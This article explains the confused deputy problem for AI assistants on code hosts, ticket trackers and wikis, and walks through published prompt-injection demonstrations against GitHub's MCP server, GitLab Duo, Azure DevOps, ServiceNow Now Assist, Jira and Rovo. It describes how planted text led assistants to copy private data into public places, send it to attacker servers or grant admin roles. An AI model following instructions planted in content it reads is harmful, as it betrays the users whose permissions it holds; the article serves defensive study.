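# AI assistants acting on content from authors with different permissions

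## The confused deputy problem on shared platforms

Many people write on shared platforms such as code hosts, wikis and ticket trackers, but each person may read and change only some of the content. Many of these platforms now have a built-in AI assistant, a program that passes text from the platform to a large language model and carries out actions that the model proposes. To summarise a discussion, draft a reply to a customer or change code, the assistant needs permission to read and write, which it borrows from a person or holds through its own account. But it reads text from everyone who can write on the platform, including people with far fewer permissions. If one of them writes a comment that steers the assistant, the assistant may open a file or change a record that the commenter could not have opened or changed directly. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, a term used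 in computer security since 1988 for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority, because it cannot tell whom it is acting for.

A principal is any person, group or program that can hold permissions and write text. A text's author is the principal who wrote it. The invoker is the principal whose request or event starts the assistant. In a chat panel, the invoker is the person viewing the page.

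### How an embedded assistant works

A run starts when someone types a question into a chat panel, mentions the assistant in a comment, or files a new issue that triggers an automated job, which code hosts call a workflow. Some platforms restrict who can start a run. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that the company's coding assistant would respond to comments on its proposed changes only when someone with write access to the repository, which holds the project's code, mentions the assistant by name.

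The software around the model then collects the text of the page, the comments under it and perhaps the results of a search, and joins them to the developer's instructions and the invoker's request in one long prompt. The model answers with text or with a tool call, a structured request that names a function, such as fetching a file or posting a comment, and fills in the values. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, so the results of one search can affect the next action. The functions often come from an MCP server, a program that offers a platform's data and functions to an AI agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November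 2024 and February 2026.

Each tool call includes a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that the platform accepts as proof of identity. The platform looks up what that identity may do and allows or refuses the call. Which calls the platform allows therefore depends on whose token the assistant holds.

An assistant in a chat panel usually acts with the permissions of the person who invokes it. Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance* describes this arrangement for Rovo, the assistant in the Jira ticket tracker and the Confluence wiki. If the person using the agent cannot view, comment on or delete a page, neither can the agent.

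When a run starts with nobody present, the assistant has no user whose permissions it can borrow, so it typically uses a service account, which belongs to a program. According to *Composite identity*, from the code host GitLab, scheduled automations there run as a dedicated service account whose role is the only limit on what they can do. Users do not always expect this. One bug report described a Rovo agent that ran inside an automation and returned links to Confluence pages that the person who triggered it could not open. Atlassian replied, in *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook*, that it had intended this behaviour and that automations always use the permissions of a fixed "connection user", whatever triggers them.

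GitHub creates a new token for the workflow at the start of each job. The token belongs to an app that GitHub installs on the repository, works only within that repository, and expires when the job finishes, if not before. It doesn't carry the personal permissions of the person who filed the issue or the person who wrote the workflow.

Some products combine identities. When a person starts one of GitLab's automated flows, the flow gets either that person's role or the service account's Developer role, whichever is more restrictive, and can access only projects open to both. This guards well against people who try to use a flow to exceed their own permissions, but it doesn't account for the permissions of the people who wrote the text the flow reads. GitLab's chat assistant does not combine identities this way.

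### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The system's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output from the compiler. Tymshare's programmers also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write files in that directory.

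The same directory held the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions. They involve a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), which is the right r over the object o. D is a confused deputy when U lacks (o, r), D has it, U sends D a request, and D exercises (o, r) as a result. At Tymshare, o was the billing file and r was the right to write to it.

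Much of Hardy's account concerns how hard it was to say what had gone wrong. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX either, because the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access might want output in it. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files open, and the programmers would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when they wrote it and became wrong when they gave the compiler its licence, a change made outside that code.

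Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It wrote statistics under its own authority and debugging output under the authority of the person who ran it, and it could not tell the operating system which authority to use for each file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this kind of permission ambient authority. A program exercises it without selecting it, so it applies to everything the program does. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. A visitor acting for a client cannot make a door open only if the client may enter, because there is no key to choose.

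Tymshare first tried to fix this by letting a program "switch hats", or announce which of its two authorities it was using. The compiler could then open the debugging file as the user, and an attempt to open the billing file that way would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had permissions other than file access. By then, the conditions for opening a file had grown to an expression with fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

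Hardy came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it, and a program cannot forge one. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The user has no capability for the billing file and so could not direct output there, and the compiler would never have to decide whether a file name is allowed.

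### A customer's ticket

Suppose a software company runs a ticket tracker for its customers. Dana, a customer, can read and write only her own tickets. Omar, a support engineer, can read every ticket and customer record and can reply to anyone. Dana files a ticket that contains a complaint and instructions meant for the assistant. Omar opens the ticket and asks the assistant to help with it. The assistant, which runs on Omar's token, follows Dana's instructions, looks up another customer's record and puts what it finds into a reply on Dana's ticket.

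| Step | What the platform checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dana files the ticket | May Dana write in her own ticket? | Yes |
| The assistant reads the ticket | May Omar read it? | Yes |
| The assistant opens another customer's record | May Omar read it? | Yes |
| The assistant posts the reply | May Omar reply to Dana? | Yes |

Every check passes, and the permissions are the ones the company wanted. Checking whether Dana may read the other customer's record would have stopped the run, but the platform never does this because no request arrives in Dana's name. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, summarised a demonstration in which researchers at the security company Cato used this pattern against Atlassian's MCP server.

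Surapani and colleagues distinguish a graph of delegation, which records who passed authority to whom, from a graph of provenance, which records where content came from and where it can flow. Omar delegated to the assistant, so the delegation is valid. Dana appears only in the provenance graph, which an ordinary access check does not use.

The software around the model does not usually fill the gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three widely available toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can call. By default, none checks whether the operator has authorised the values in a call, such as the account that will receive a payment. In Omar's case, even a check on values would have to take into account who had influenced them,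 because Omar is allowed to open any customer's record.

Assistants usually don't check who wrote the content they act on, but some do. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that the agent ignores comments from people without write permission. On a support desk, though, the most important text comes from customers, so an assistant that ignored them would be of little use.

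Whether Dana's ticket is a case of the confused deputy problem depends on the definition, because she wrote text that the assistant read but never sent it a request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to cases in which the invoker lacks the permission, as when an employee asks an agent for salaries that only the agent can look up. Omar's assistant is not a confused deputy by that definition, because Omar may read everything it read. The wider sense, which covers authors as well as invokers, suits shared platforms better. A combined identity like GitLab's would stop the employee in the salary example but would not stop Dana.

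### Prompt injection

Dana's text is an example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in material it reads, against the wishes of the invoker or operator. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the attacker is the user and tricks the model into saying something embarrassing or harmful.

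The UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out the limits of the analogy in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, points out that SQL injection can be properly fixed with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. A language model doesn't separate commands from data in this way. The developer's instructions, Omar's question and Dana's ticket all become one sequence of tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the model predicts what comes next.

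He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In his view, a developer can fix a classical confused deputy like the one at Tymshare, but can only reduce the likelihood and damage of confusion in a language model. He therefore puts most weight on deterministic checks that limit what the system can do, and advises that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) develops a more general version that intersects the permissions of every principal who influenced an action.

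Forbidding the model to follow any instruction it reads would not solve the problem, because some tasks require it to. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe. The oven temperature is an instruction from an unknown website, and the agent should follow it. They define indirect prompt injection, which arrives through a document or web page, as an instruction that both comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's objective. The condition about the source needs care on a shared platform, where Dana's login confirms who she is but does not entitle her to direct Omar's assistant.

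### Why capabilities do not carry over to prose

Hardy's remedy depends on requests that identify a record with a reference that also grants access to it. Dana's ticket can describe another customer's record in ordinary words, which grant no access. The assistant finds the record by searching with Omar's token, so, as at Tymshare, one principal names the target and another supplies the authority.

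A stricter design would give the assistant only a few capabilities, perhaps one to read customer records and one to reply on the current ticket. This would limit the damage but not remove the problem. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved for programs in general that capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. They call a program free of such attacks if, for every protected location, either the attacker cannot control what the program writes there or the attacker could have written the same value directly. Capabilities prevent these attacks when the attacker must supply the reference, as Hardy's user did, but not when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker only influences its use. In one of their examples, a privileged program writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending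 on a yes-or-no value that the attacker can set. The attacker decides what the program writes even though no capability changes hands. An assistant that reads a ticket and then chooses among the tools it holds is in the same position.

Tracking provenance does work in the model used by Rajani and colleagues. The system labels each value with the standing of the least trusted principal who has influenced it, and blocks any write of a value with too low a label to a protected location. Complete protection requires tracking influence on which branch the program takes as well as on the values it copies. But some influence is legitimate and has to be allowed. In their version of the compiler story, the compiler itself records what each user owes in the billing file. A user who compiles a longer program properly changes that amount, so they let the programmer mark such code as a deliberate exception.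 Support tickets involve many similar cases, since any reply to Dana's ticket has to be influenced by what the ticket says.

Surapani and colleagues, who find the combination of strict capabilities and natural-language tasks unexplored, name three differences between the operating-system case and the agent case:

- The component that decides is probabilistic and depends on its prompt. Hardy could trace exactly what the compiler would do with a file name, but a model may refuse a request in one run and follow it in the next.
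- The authority is spread over people, operators, software, subordinate agents and outside services, where Hardy's compiler had two sources on one machine. In their example a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices, the agent hands part of the work to a second agent without passing on the read-only limit, and a payment service then receives a perfectly valid credential.
- The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response. Tymshare's user had to type a file name where the compiler expected one, so there was at least a definite place to put a check.

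Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider two runs with identical prompts. In one, a colleague with the necessary rights wrote the document that leads to an action; in the other, an attacker without those rights wrote the same words. They prove that a deterministic rule based only on the prompt must treat both runs the same, so it either allows the attacker's action or blocks the colleague's. The platform usually records who wrote the document, but the model does not have that information unless someone puts it in the prompt.

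### Stolen data and altered records

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Omar's assistant meets all three. The ability to reply on a ticket, load an image or offer a link is enough to send information out. Willison lists more than a dozen reports of such weaknesses in AI products since 2023, including real cases on code hosts. He writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. Those fixes do not protect a user who recreates the combination by connecting several tools.

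Willison's conditions cover data theft, which is a failure of secrecy, but not failures of integrity, in which someone causes an action or a change without the authority to do so. Dana's text could lead the assistant to mark her invoice as paid even if the assistant had no access to private data and no way to send data out. The assistant would only need to read her ticket and be able to write to the accounts. Hardy's story is also about integrity, since the user destroyed the billing records without reading them.

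Security engineers track secrecy and integrity with separate labels. A secrecy label records where data came from and so who may receive it. Miller and colleagues describe the classic rules, under which a program may read only material at or below its clearance and write only to places at or above it, so secrets cannot reach places with lower clearance. An integrity label records how far a piece of content may influence actions, because less trusted text could corrupt more trusted records. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt adapt an older rule from Biba, under which a program that reads less trusted information drops to that information's integrity level.

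The reply on Dana's ticket breaks both kinds of rule, since her text determined the action and the reply contained data she is not allowed to see. If the company stopped the assistant from posting where customers can read, the other customer's record would be protected from her, but her text could still make the assistant change anything that Omar can change.

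## Code hosts: private code exposed through issues and merge requests

In May 2025 two security companies showed how a stranger could get private material out of a code host by writing text in a public project and waiting for a developer's AI assistant to read it. One demonstration used GitHub and the other GitLab. In both, the developer made a harmless request and the assistant had the developer's permissions, as Omar's did in the ticket example. Neither company reported a theft from a real user.

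On a code host, an issue is a bug report or a request that people discuss on its own page. A pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request, proposes a change to the code for others to review. On a public project, people with no role in it can usually submit both.

### A public issue on GitHub

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used GitHub's official MCP server to connect a GitHub account to Claude Desktop, running the then-new Claude 4 Opus. The account owned several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. They then filed an issue in the public repository and included instructions for an agent in it, as any GitHub user could have done.

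The account's owner asked Claude to look at the game's open issues. Claude fetched them and followed the instructions in the planted one. It collected information from the private repositories and put it in a new pull request on the game, where anyone could read it. The information included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The author of the issue had no access to the private repositories, but Claude was using the owner's token. GitHub's permission checks allowed each call, because an owner may read issues, read private repositories and propose changes to a public one. No check covered the whole run to decide whether an agent that has read a stranger's text may then copy information from a private repository to a public one. Invariant Labs calls such a sequence a "toxic agent flow". Some earlier attacks on MCP users relied on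 a malicious tool, but every tool in this attack was genuine.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner write that the weakness affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. This is true of the permissions, which stay the same when the model changes, but how often an agent follows instructions planted in an issue may depend on the model. They describe results for one model and give no success rate. They also say that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss the attack, again without figures. The demonstration shows that a fairly simple injection could work on a new and extensively safety-trained model, but not how likely it was to work.

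### Whether GitHub had anything to patch

Invariant Labs describes the problem as architectural. It says the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem alone by patching the server. The company recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule for Guardrails, a product it sells, that raises a violation if an agent works on two repositories in one session. In the demonstration, the rule would have applied as soon as Claude moved from the game's repository to a private one.

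The researchers say that this rule preserves full functionality within authorised boundaries. But a developer whose task spans two repositories, such as a program and a library it uses, would have to split the work between sessions. The rule also relies on everything in a repository having the same readers. If a public project has confidential issues, a stranger's comment could lead an agent to one of them without the agent leaving the project. And since the rule only restricts movement between repositories, a planted issue could still make the agent damage the repository it was filed in.

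DevClass agreed in *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* that everything in the attack worked as designed, and judged that products like Guardrails were not a complete fix either. It also reported a proposal to add an optional filter to the MCP server. The filter would show an agent only issues, pull requests and comments from people who can already push code (upload changes) to the repository. DevClass called the idea interesting but crude, because the filter would probably remove many useful contributions. With the filter on, a maintainer who asks an agent to go through bug reports from the public would get very little.

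The proposal suggests that Invariant Labs understated what a server can do. GitHub has records of who wrote each issue and which repositories are private, and it could use them before any text reaches the model. The filter would have kept the planted issue away from Claude without any change to Claude Desktop, and GitHub later built filtering by author into its Agentic Workflows. But filtering removes a function that some users want rather than correcting an error. GitHub's server also cannot control an agent's other tools. If the agent can send email, it can leak private code that way without another call to GitHub.

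### Hidden text on GitLab

GitLab Duo is the assistant built into GitLab. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, describes it as running on Anthropic's Claude, without giving a version. To answer a question, Duo analysed everything on the page, including descriptions, comments and source code. The researchers planted instructions in merge requests, issues, comments, source code and commit messages (developers' notes on their changes), and Duo responded to them in every location. The researchers could also disguise the instructions so that someone viewing the page would not notice them.

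In the main demonstration, the researchers hid instructions in the source code of a merge request on a public project. The victim asked Duo an ordinary question about the file. Duo could look up any merge request the victim was allowed to open, even from a different page, so it fetched code changes from one of the victim's private projects.

The code then left through the victim's browser. Duo wrote its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, and GitLab's web page converted them to HTML line by line as they arrived, so the page could treat part of an answer as live HTML before it had the context to treat it as plain text. GitLab's sanitiser, a program that strips dangerous elements from HTML, blocked most ways of running a script but by default let images, forms and links through. Duo's answer contained an image with an address on the attacker's server, and the browser sent the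 private code in its request for the image.

As on GitHub, a stranger wrote the text, and the assistant acted on it with the permissions of the user who invoked it. GitLab correctly concluded that the victim could read the private merge request, but it did not check whether a server outside GitLab should receive what Duo had read there. Legit Security points out that the same technique could have exposed confidential issues, such as a report of an unfixed security flaw.

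In other tests, which involved no theft, the researchers got Duo to recommend code that included a malicious package and to present a dangerous link as safe. They also found that hidden text could make Duo describe a malicious merge request as harmless. These are integrity failures that don't require Duo to have merge permission, because it can mislead a reviewer who does.

### Closing the way out

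Legit Security reported the problem to GitLab on 12 February 2025. GitLab stopped Duo's interface from displaying elements, such as images and forms, that point to domains outside gitlab.com, and the attack no longer worked by the time the researchers published. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre recommends this kind of deterministic limit. It holds even when the model has followed the hidden instructions, so GitLab did not have to make Claude recognise every way of hiding them.

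The fix blocks one route for leaking private code. It doesn't stop an injected prompt from making the assistant say that an unsafe merge request is safe, because that attack needs no image or form. GitLab told Legit Security that it had fixed both the prompt injection and the HTML injection, but the only change the researchers describe concerns HTML. A June 2026 version of GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* still lists instructions in files, issues, comments and merge request descriptions among the common ways to attack its agents.

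GitHub could not have prevented its leak as easily, because the private data was exposed through a pull request, one of the main things people use GitHub for. A ban on outside domains would have made no difference, since the data never left GitHub's own site.

### Azure DevOps in July 2026

More than a year later, researchers found the same pattern on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for hosting code and managing projects. Manifold Security published the finding on 21 July 2026, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security vendor Secure.com. Its proof of concept used a hidden comment in a pull request description, which an AI agent could read but which didn't appear in the browser. When a developer asked an agent to review the pull request, the comment could direct the agent to data in other projects. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding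 Agents*, reported that the agent acted with the developer's permissions.

Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps marked some text as untrusted before the model read it. According to the security vendor Aviatrix, the server was vulnerable because it did not protect pull request descriptions in this way.

Unlike GitHub, Microsoft therefore had a specific omission to correct. But even with the descriptions marked, the agent could still access every project the developer can open, and the model would have to take the mark into account each time.

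### How GitLab rates the risk

GitLab uses Willison's "lethal trifecta" in its documentation but replaces his third condition, a way to send information out, with action that no human has approved. GitLab treats deleting issues and posting spam as harms, as well as leaking data, so its version also covers some integrity failures.

GitLab then assesses three settings in which its agents run, assuming the agents have every available tool. In the table, a top-level group is the outermost container for an organisation's projects on GitLab.

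| Setting | What the agent can read | Where it can send data | GitLab's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote flows, which run as automated jobs | What the person who started the flow can read, within one top-level group, plus public content elsewhere | Projects in that group; a sandbox blocks outside connections | The restrictions break the trifecta |
| Chat on the GitLab website | Whatever the user can read on GitLab | Public and private GitLab projects | Full trifecta unless tools are strictly limited; security relies mainly on human approval |
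| Chat and flows in a code editor | The same, plus the working directory on the developer's computer | GitLab projects and the open internet | Full trifecta unless tools are strictly limited; security relies mainly on human approval |

An agent in the GitLab website's chat, where the 2025 leak occurred, can now write to public projects. Private data could therefore leak as it did in the GitHub demonstration, and the block on outside images and forms does not apply to what the agent writes.

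The better rating for remote flows depends on how an organisation arranges its projects. If one top-level group contains both private and public projects, confining the agent to that group does not keep private data out of public view. In one of GitLab's examples, an agent reviews a merge request on a public project and posts a secret token from the automated job in its review comment. The token leaves through GitLab itself, so blocking outside connections doesn't prevent the leak. GitLab's composite identity doesn't prevent it either if the service account and the person who started the flow are both allowed to comment. Removing tools is more effective, and GitLab advises against giving a code review agent the ability to run commands, which the agent in this example used to obtain the token.

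An agent running in a code editor can reach things that GitLab's permissions do not cover. GitLab gives the example of an agent that reads a merge request from a stranger and then publishes a private login key from the developer's computer. Running the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, limits what it can reach.

GitLab also scans for injected instructions, using technology from the security company HiddenLayer. By default, GitLab.com logs suspected attacks without blocking them, and a group owner has to turn blocking on. In both of GitLab's examples, the instructions get past its safeguards undetected.

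The documentation also suggests a simple form of privilege separation, in which the part of a system that reads untrusted text cannot act. One agent reads the merge request and prepares an analysis. A second agent, which never sees the merge request, posts the analysis as a comment and can do nothing else. GitLab accepts that an injection may spoil the analysis. The design prevents a planted instruction from making the reading agent edit or delete anything, but it is weaker against leaks. In GitLab's sample configuration, the reading agent can open files, so hidden text in the merge request could lead it to copy a private file into its analysis, which the second agent could then post.

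### Whether users can review each action

One could object that the developer should have stopped the agent in these demonstrations. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, and DevClass notes that the MCP specification calls for human approval. Confirmation might have prevented the leak in the GitHub case. The owner had asked only about issues in a game's public repository, so a call to a private repository should have looked odd, and the last call was to publish the owner's salary.

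Milanta and Beurer-Kellner doubt that users are this attentive. They suspect that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does, though they offer no data on approval habits. DevClass adds that checking every call becomes a burden for heavy users, and that a confirmation protects them only if they examine all the details. People may also read calls less closely after approving several harmless ones in a row.

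Even an attentive user could not have stopped the GitLab leak by reviewing actions, because the assistant never proposed one that the user could refuse. The victim asked a question, and the browser sent the private code out while displaying the answer. The instructions were invisible, so the victim had no reason to be suspicious.

GitLab's current approval rules have similar limits. On the website, chat requires the user's approval for calls that write to GitLab, and in a code editor it also requires approval for terminal commands. An agent on the website can therefore read a private project without approval, and the user has no chance to intervene until it tries to write something. Remote flows have no approval step.

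GitLab suggests making review easier by letting the agent read from many places but write only to the user's local files. The user then inspects the finished text before publishing it. This replaces a series of interruptions with one decision, made when the user can see everything about to become public. However, the agent can't post its own reviews and replies, and the user still has to recognise private material in the text.

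## Ticket trackers and wikis: ServiceNow, Jira, Confluence and Slack

In the code-host demonstrations, a stranger planted the text in a public project or a merge request. On a company's internal systems, the author can be a colleague with a valid account whose access the company has deliberately kept very limited. An assistant working for someone senior can let that colleague get around those limits without any data leaving the company's platform.

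### A colleague's ticket on ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work, and its AI agents are called Now Assist. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, published a demonstration by its researcher Aaron Costello. He deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads and categorises incident tickets. The other can read, create and update tickets and many other kinds of task record.

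Costello then created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for an agent. When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, it followed the instructions and enlisted the second agent. Text from a ticket the user was not allowed to open then appeared in the user's own ticket.

The agents used the administrator's authority because Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, unless configured otherwise. The administrator was allowed to read and edit both tickets. ServiceNow's access rules blocked the low-privileged user's attempt to open the other ticket directly. But the platform did not check whether the author of the instructions could read the ticket that the instructions referred to, or whether the readers of the destination ticket were allowed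 to see what the agent was about to write there, though either check would have stopped the copy.

As in the GitHub demonstration, the attack needed no outside server, because the user could already read the place where the data ended up. The platform's records would show an administrator's agents updating a ticket, which is routine. Costello therefore recommends comparing the tools an agent used with its original task, since an agent asked to categorise one ticket has no reason to open another and copy from it.

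In another test, Costello used more elaborate instructions to get an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. This is an integrity failure that outlasts the run, because the user keeps the permissions and no longer needs to misuse an assistant. Where the company had set up outgoing email, he could also get the agents to send the contents of records to an outside address.

### How one agent recruits another

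Three default settings let the categorising agent find its more powerful colleague:

- The language model behind the agents must support "agent discovery". Both of the models that customers could choose when Costello wrote supported it.
- The agents must belong to the same team. ServiceNow puts agents in one team automatically when a customer deploys them to the same channel, and Costello says customers often don't realise this.
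- Each agent must be discoverable, and ServiceNow marks an agent as discoverable when a customer publishes it.

Two background components then match tasks to agents. One manages the flow of information and delegates tasks. When it needs an agent for a task, the other, called the Orchestrator, searches the team for the most suitable discoverable one. If a request needs something the first agent can't do, the system can bring in another without anyone planning the combination in advance. This also helps someone who writes a malicious ticket, because they don't need to know which agents the company has installed.

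Giving an agent that reads untrusted text only harmless tools is a common precaution, but it is weaker when agents can recruit each other. An administrator who inspected the categorising agent would find that its job was to read and summarise. With discovery switched on, though, the text it reads can trigger the use of any tool held by a discoverable agent on its team. The administrator therefore has to assess the whole team, and reassess it whenever someone publishes another agent to the channel.

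Both agents ran as the administrator, so the second agent added functions but no permissions. Costello advises splitting agents into small teams, each with a single job. This limits what a planted instruction can do, but the remaining actions still run with the administrator's authority. He accepts that a hijacked agent could still misuse whatever its own team can do. The split also prevents agents in different teams from helping each other with requests that nobody foresaw.

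He also advises running powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person approves each action, and reports that the attack succeeds only when tools run unsupervised. A system-wide ServiceNow setting, off by default, can override this protection. When it is on, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those an administrator marked for supervision.

### Why ServiceNow called the behaviour intended

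ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and changed its documentation to explain the risks of these configurations more clearly. Costello partly agreed, telling the security news site The Hacker News, "It isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". He attributed that behaviour to default configuration options.

There is a reasonable case for ServiceNow's position. Administrators need agents that can edit tickets, the company advertises agents' ability to share work, and customers can change every setting involved. No component exceeded its permissions. A patch that stopped agents from acting with the authority of whoever invoked them would also break most of what people use them for.

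Costello calls these settings misconfigurations, but a customer who accepted the defaults for discovery and teams would have them. It isn't fair to say that an administrator chose a grouping the platform made automatically. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was also on throughout the tests, so customers who relied on it would have felt safer than they were.

ServiceNow's access settings also don't cover the people whose text an agent reads. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, a customer can define who may discover or invoke an agent and, separately, which data the agent may reach once invoked. In Costello's test, the first setting worked as intended and only the administrator could start the agents, but the low-privileged user didn't need to start them.

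The index lists AppOmni's work as research into a risk, not as a report of an incident. Costello doesn't say how often the agents followed the planted text. AppOmni also sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour. His account shows that the defaults permitted the attack, but it can't be used to estimate how many companies are exposed.

### A customer's ticket in Jira Service Management

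On 19 June 2025, the network security company Cato Networks published a demonstration that closely resembles the earlier example of Dana's ticket. It used Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk product, which gives a company's customers a web portal for filing requests. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) filed a request containing hidden instructions through such a portal. A support engineer then handled it with Claude Sonnet, which was connected to the company's data through the MCP server that Atlassian had launched the month before. Claude followed the instructions, collected internal data that the customer should not have seen, and wrote it into the customer's ticket.

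As in Dana's case, the engineer had permission to do both the reading and the writing, and nobody checked the author's permissions. Unlike the ServiceNow user, this author does not have to work for the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the attacker as an anonymous external user, and Waizel and colleagues found many companies' service portals with an ordinary web search. The attacker never accessed the MCP server. Willison quoted Atlassian's description of that server as a way to perform multi-step actions while keeping data secure. The permissions held in the narrow sense that the engineer's access never grew.

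Waizel and colleagues also sketch an attack that they did not carry out. An intruder takes over the email account of a partner company that is allowed to submit feature requests, and uses it to file a request containing planted instructions. When a product manager later answers the request with an AI-generated reply, the assistant follows those instructions and also adds a comment to every open Jira issue with a link to a fake Confluence page. The next day, an engineer who never saw the original request follows the link, and malware reaches the engineer's computer.

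In this hypothetical scenario, an authorship check would fail because the platform would record the partner as the author, and a rule that trusted text from established partners would let the instructions through. It would be better to check whether the partner was allowed to take the action. The partner had no right to comment on all of the company's issues, so this check would have blocked the comments no matter who was using the account.

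Cato recommended a rule, enforced by its own product, that blocks or reports any remote MCP call that creates, adds or edits something. Blocking these calls would have kept the internal data out of the ticket, but it would also have stopped the assistant from posting legitimate replies or updating a ticket's status. Reporting them preserves those functions, but the customer may read the data before anyone reads the alert.

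Atlassian treats this as a risk for customers to manage. In a general note on MCP, it calls connecting such a client to its products a "customer-elected action" and warns that AI models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions. It suggests giving the AI as little access as possible, requiring a person's approval before any action that changes data, and logging what the AI does. Customers choose which AI program to connect, and Atlassian can't control how that program handles the text. But Atlassian, like GitHub, runs the server and has a record of who wrote the text, and the precautions in the note don't use that record.

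### Hidden instructions in a document for Rovo

Rovo is Atlassian's own assistant, so Atlassian cannot blame an outside client for its behaviour. On 5 August 2026 the AI security company PromptArmor described an attack on Rovo in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. A user finds a guide to organising a backlog of work, uploads it to Rovo and asks for help with their Jira tickets. The guide contains hidden instructions. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the user asked, and then sends what it finds to a server belonging to the guide's author.

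Rovo added the data to a web address and opened that address without asking for approval. As with the image in GitLab Duo's answer, the request carried the data to the attacker's server. A designer who requires approval only for actions that change something would allow this, because opening a page looks like reading.

Rovo acted with the user's permissions and collected only content that the user could access. According to PromptArmor, Rovo had no check on addresses, so nothing prevented it from opening one it had assembled itself. Such a check could distinguish an address the user typed from one the agent had just built from ticket contents.

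PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News (2026) objects that the user still has to give Rovo the poisoned content and make a request, and that PromptArmor showed only that the sending step needs no separate approval. That is a fair objection to the demonstration, but PromptArmor adds that the instructions could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connected application, without the user uploading anything.

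Some customers had heard that this could not happen. In April 2026, Valeri Colon, a Community Champion on Atlassian's user forum, answered "no" to the question in Atlassian Community's *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* She reasoned that Rovo handles the contents of a file as data and that user content can't override system instructions. PromptArmor's test contradicted this four months later. The post is not a statement by Atlassian, but it shows how easily people come to believe that language models separate data from instructions, which they do not. Colon also pointed out that AI features cannot bypass the permissions of Atlassian's products. That remained true throughout the attack but did not prevent it.

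### Why switching off web search did not help

The attack still worked after PromptArmor turned off "Enable web search" for the whole organisation, although that was the obvious setting for keeping Rovo off the internet. The setting removed the tool that sends queries to a search engine but not the one that opens web pages. The attack needed only the second tool, because the planted text supplied the address.

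The mistake was a natural one, given how Atlassian presented the feature. When it announced web search for custom agents, Atlassian suggested enabling it for an agent that does market research and keeping it disabled for one that handles internal policy. Anyone following that advice would probably assume the second agent had no access to the web. The switch was named for the web search feature that users see, but the attack depended on a function that web search also used.

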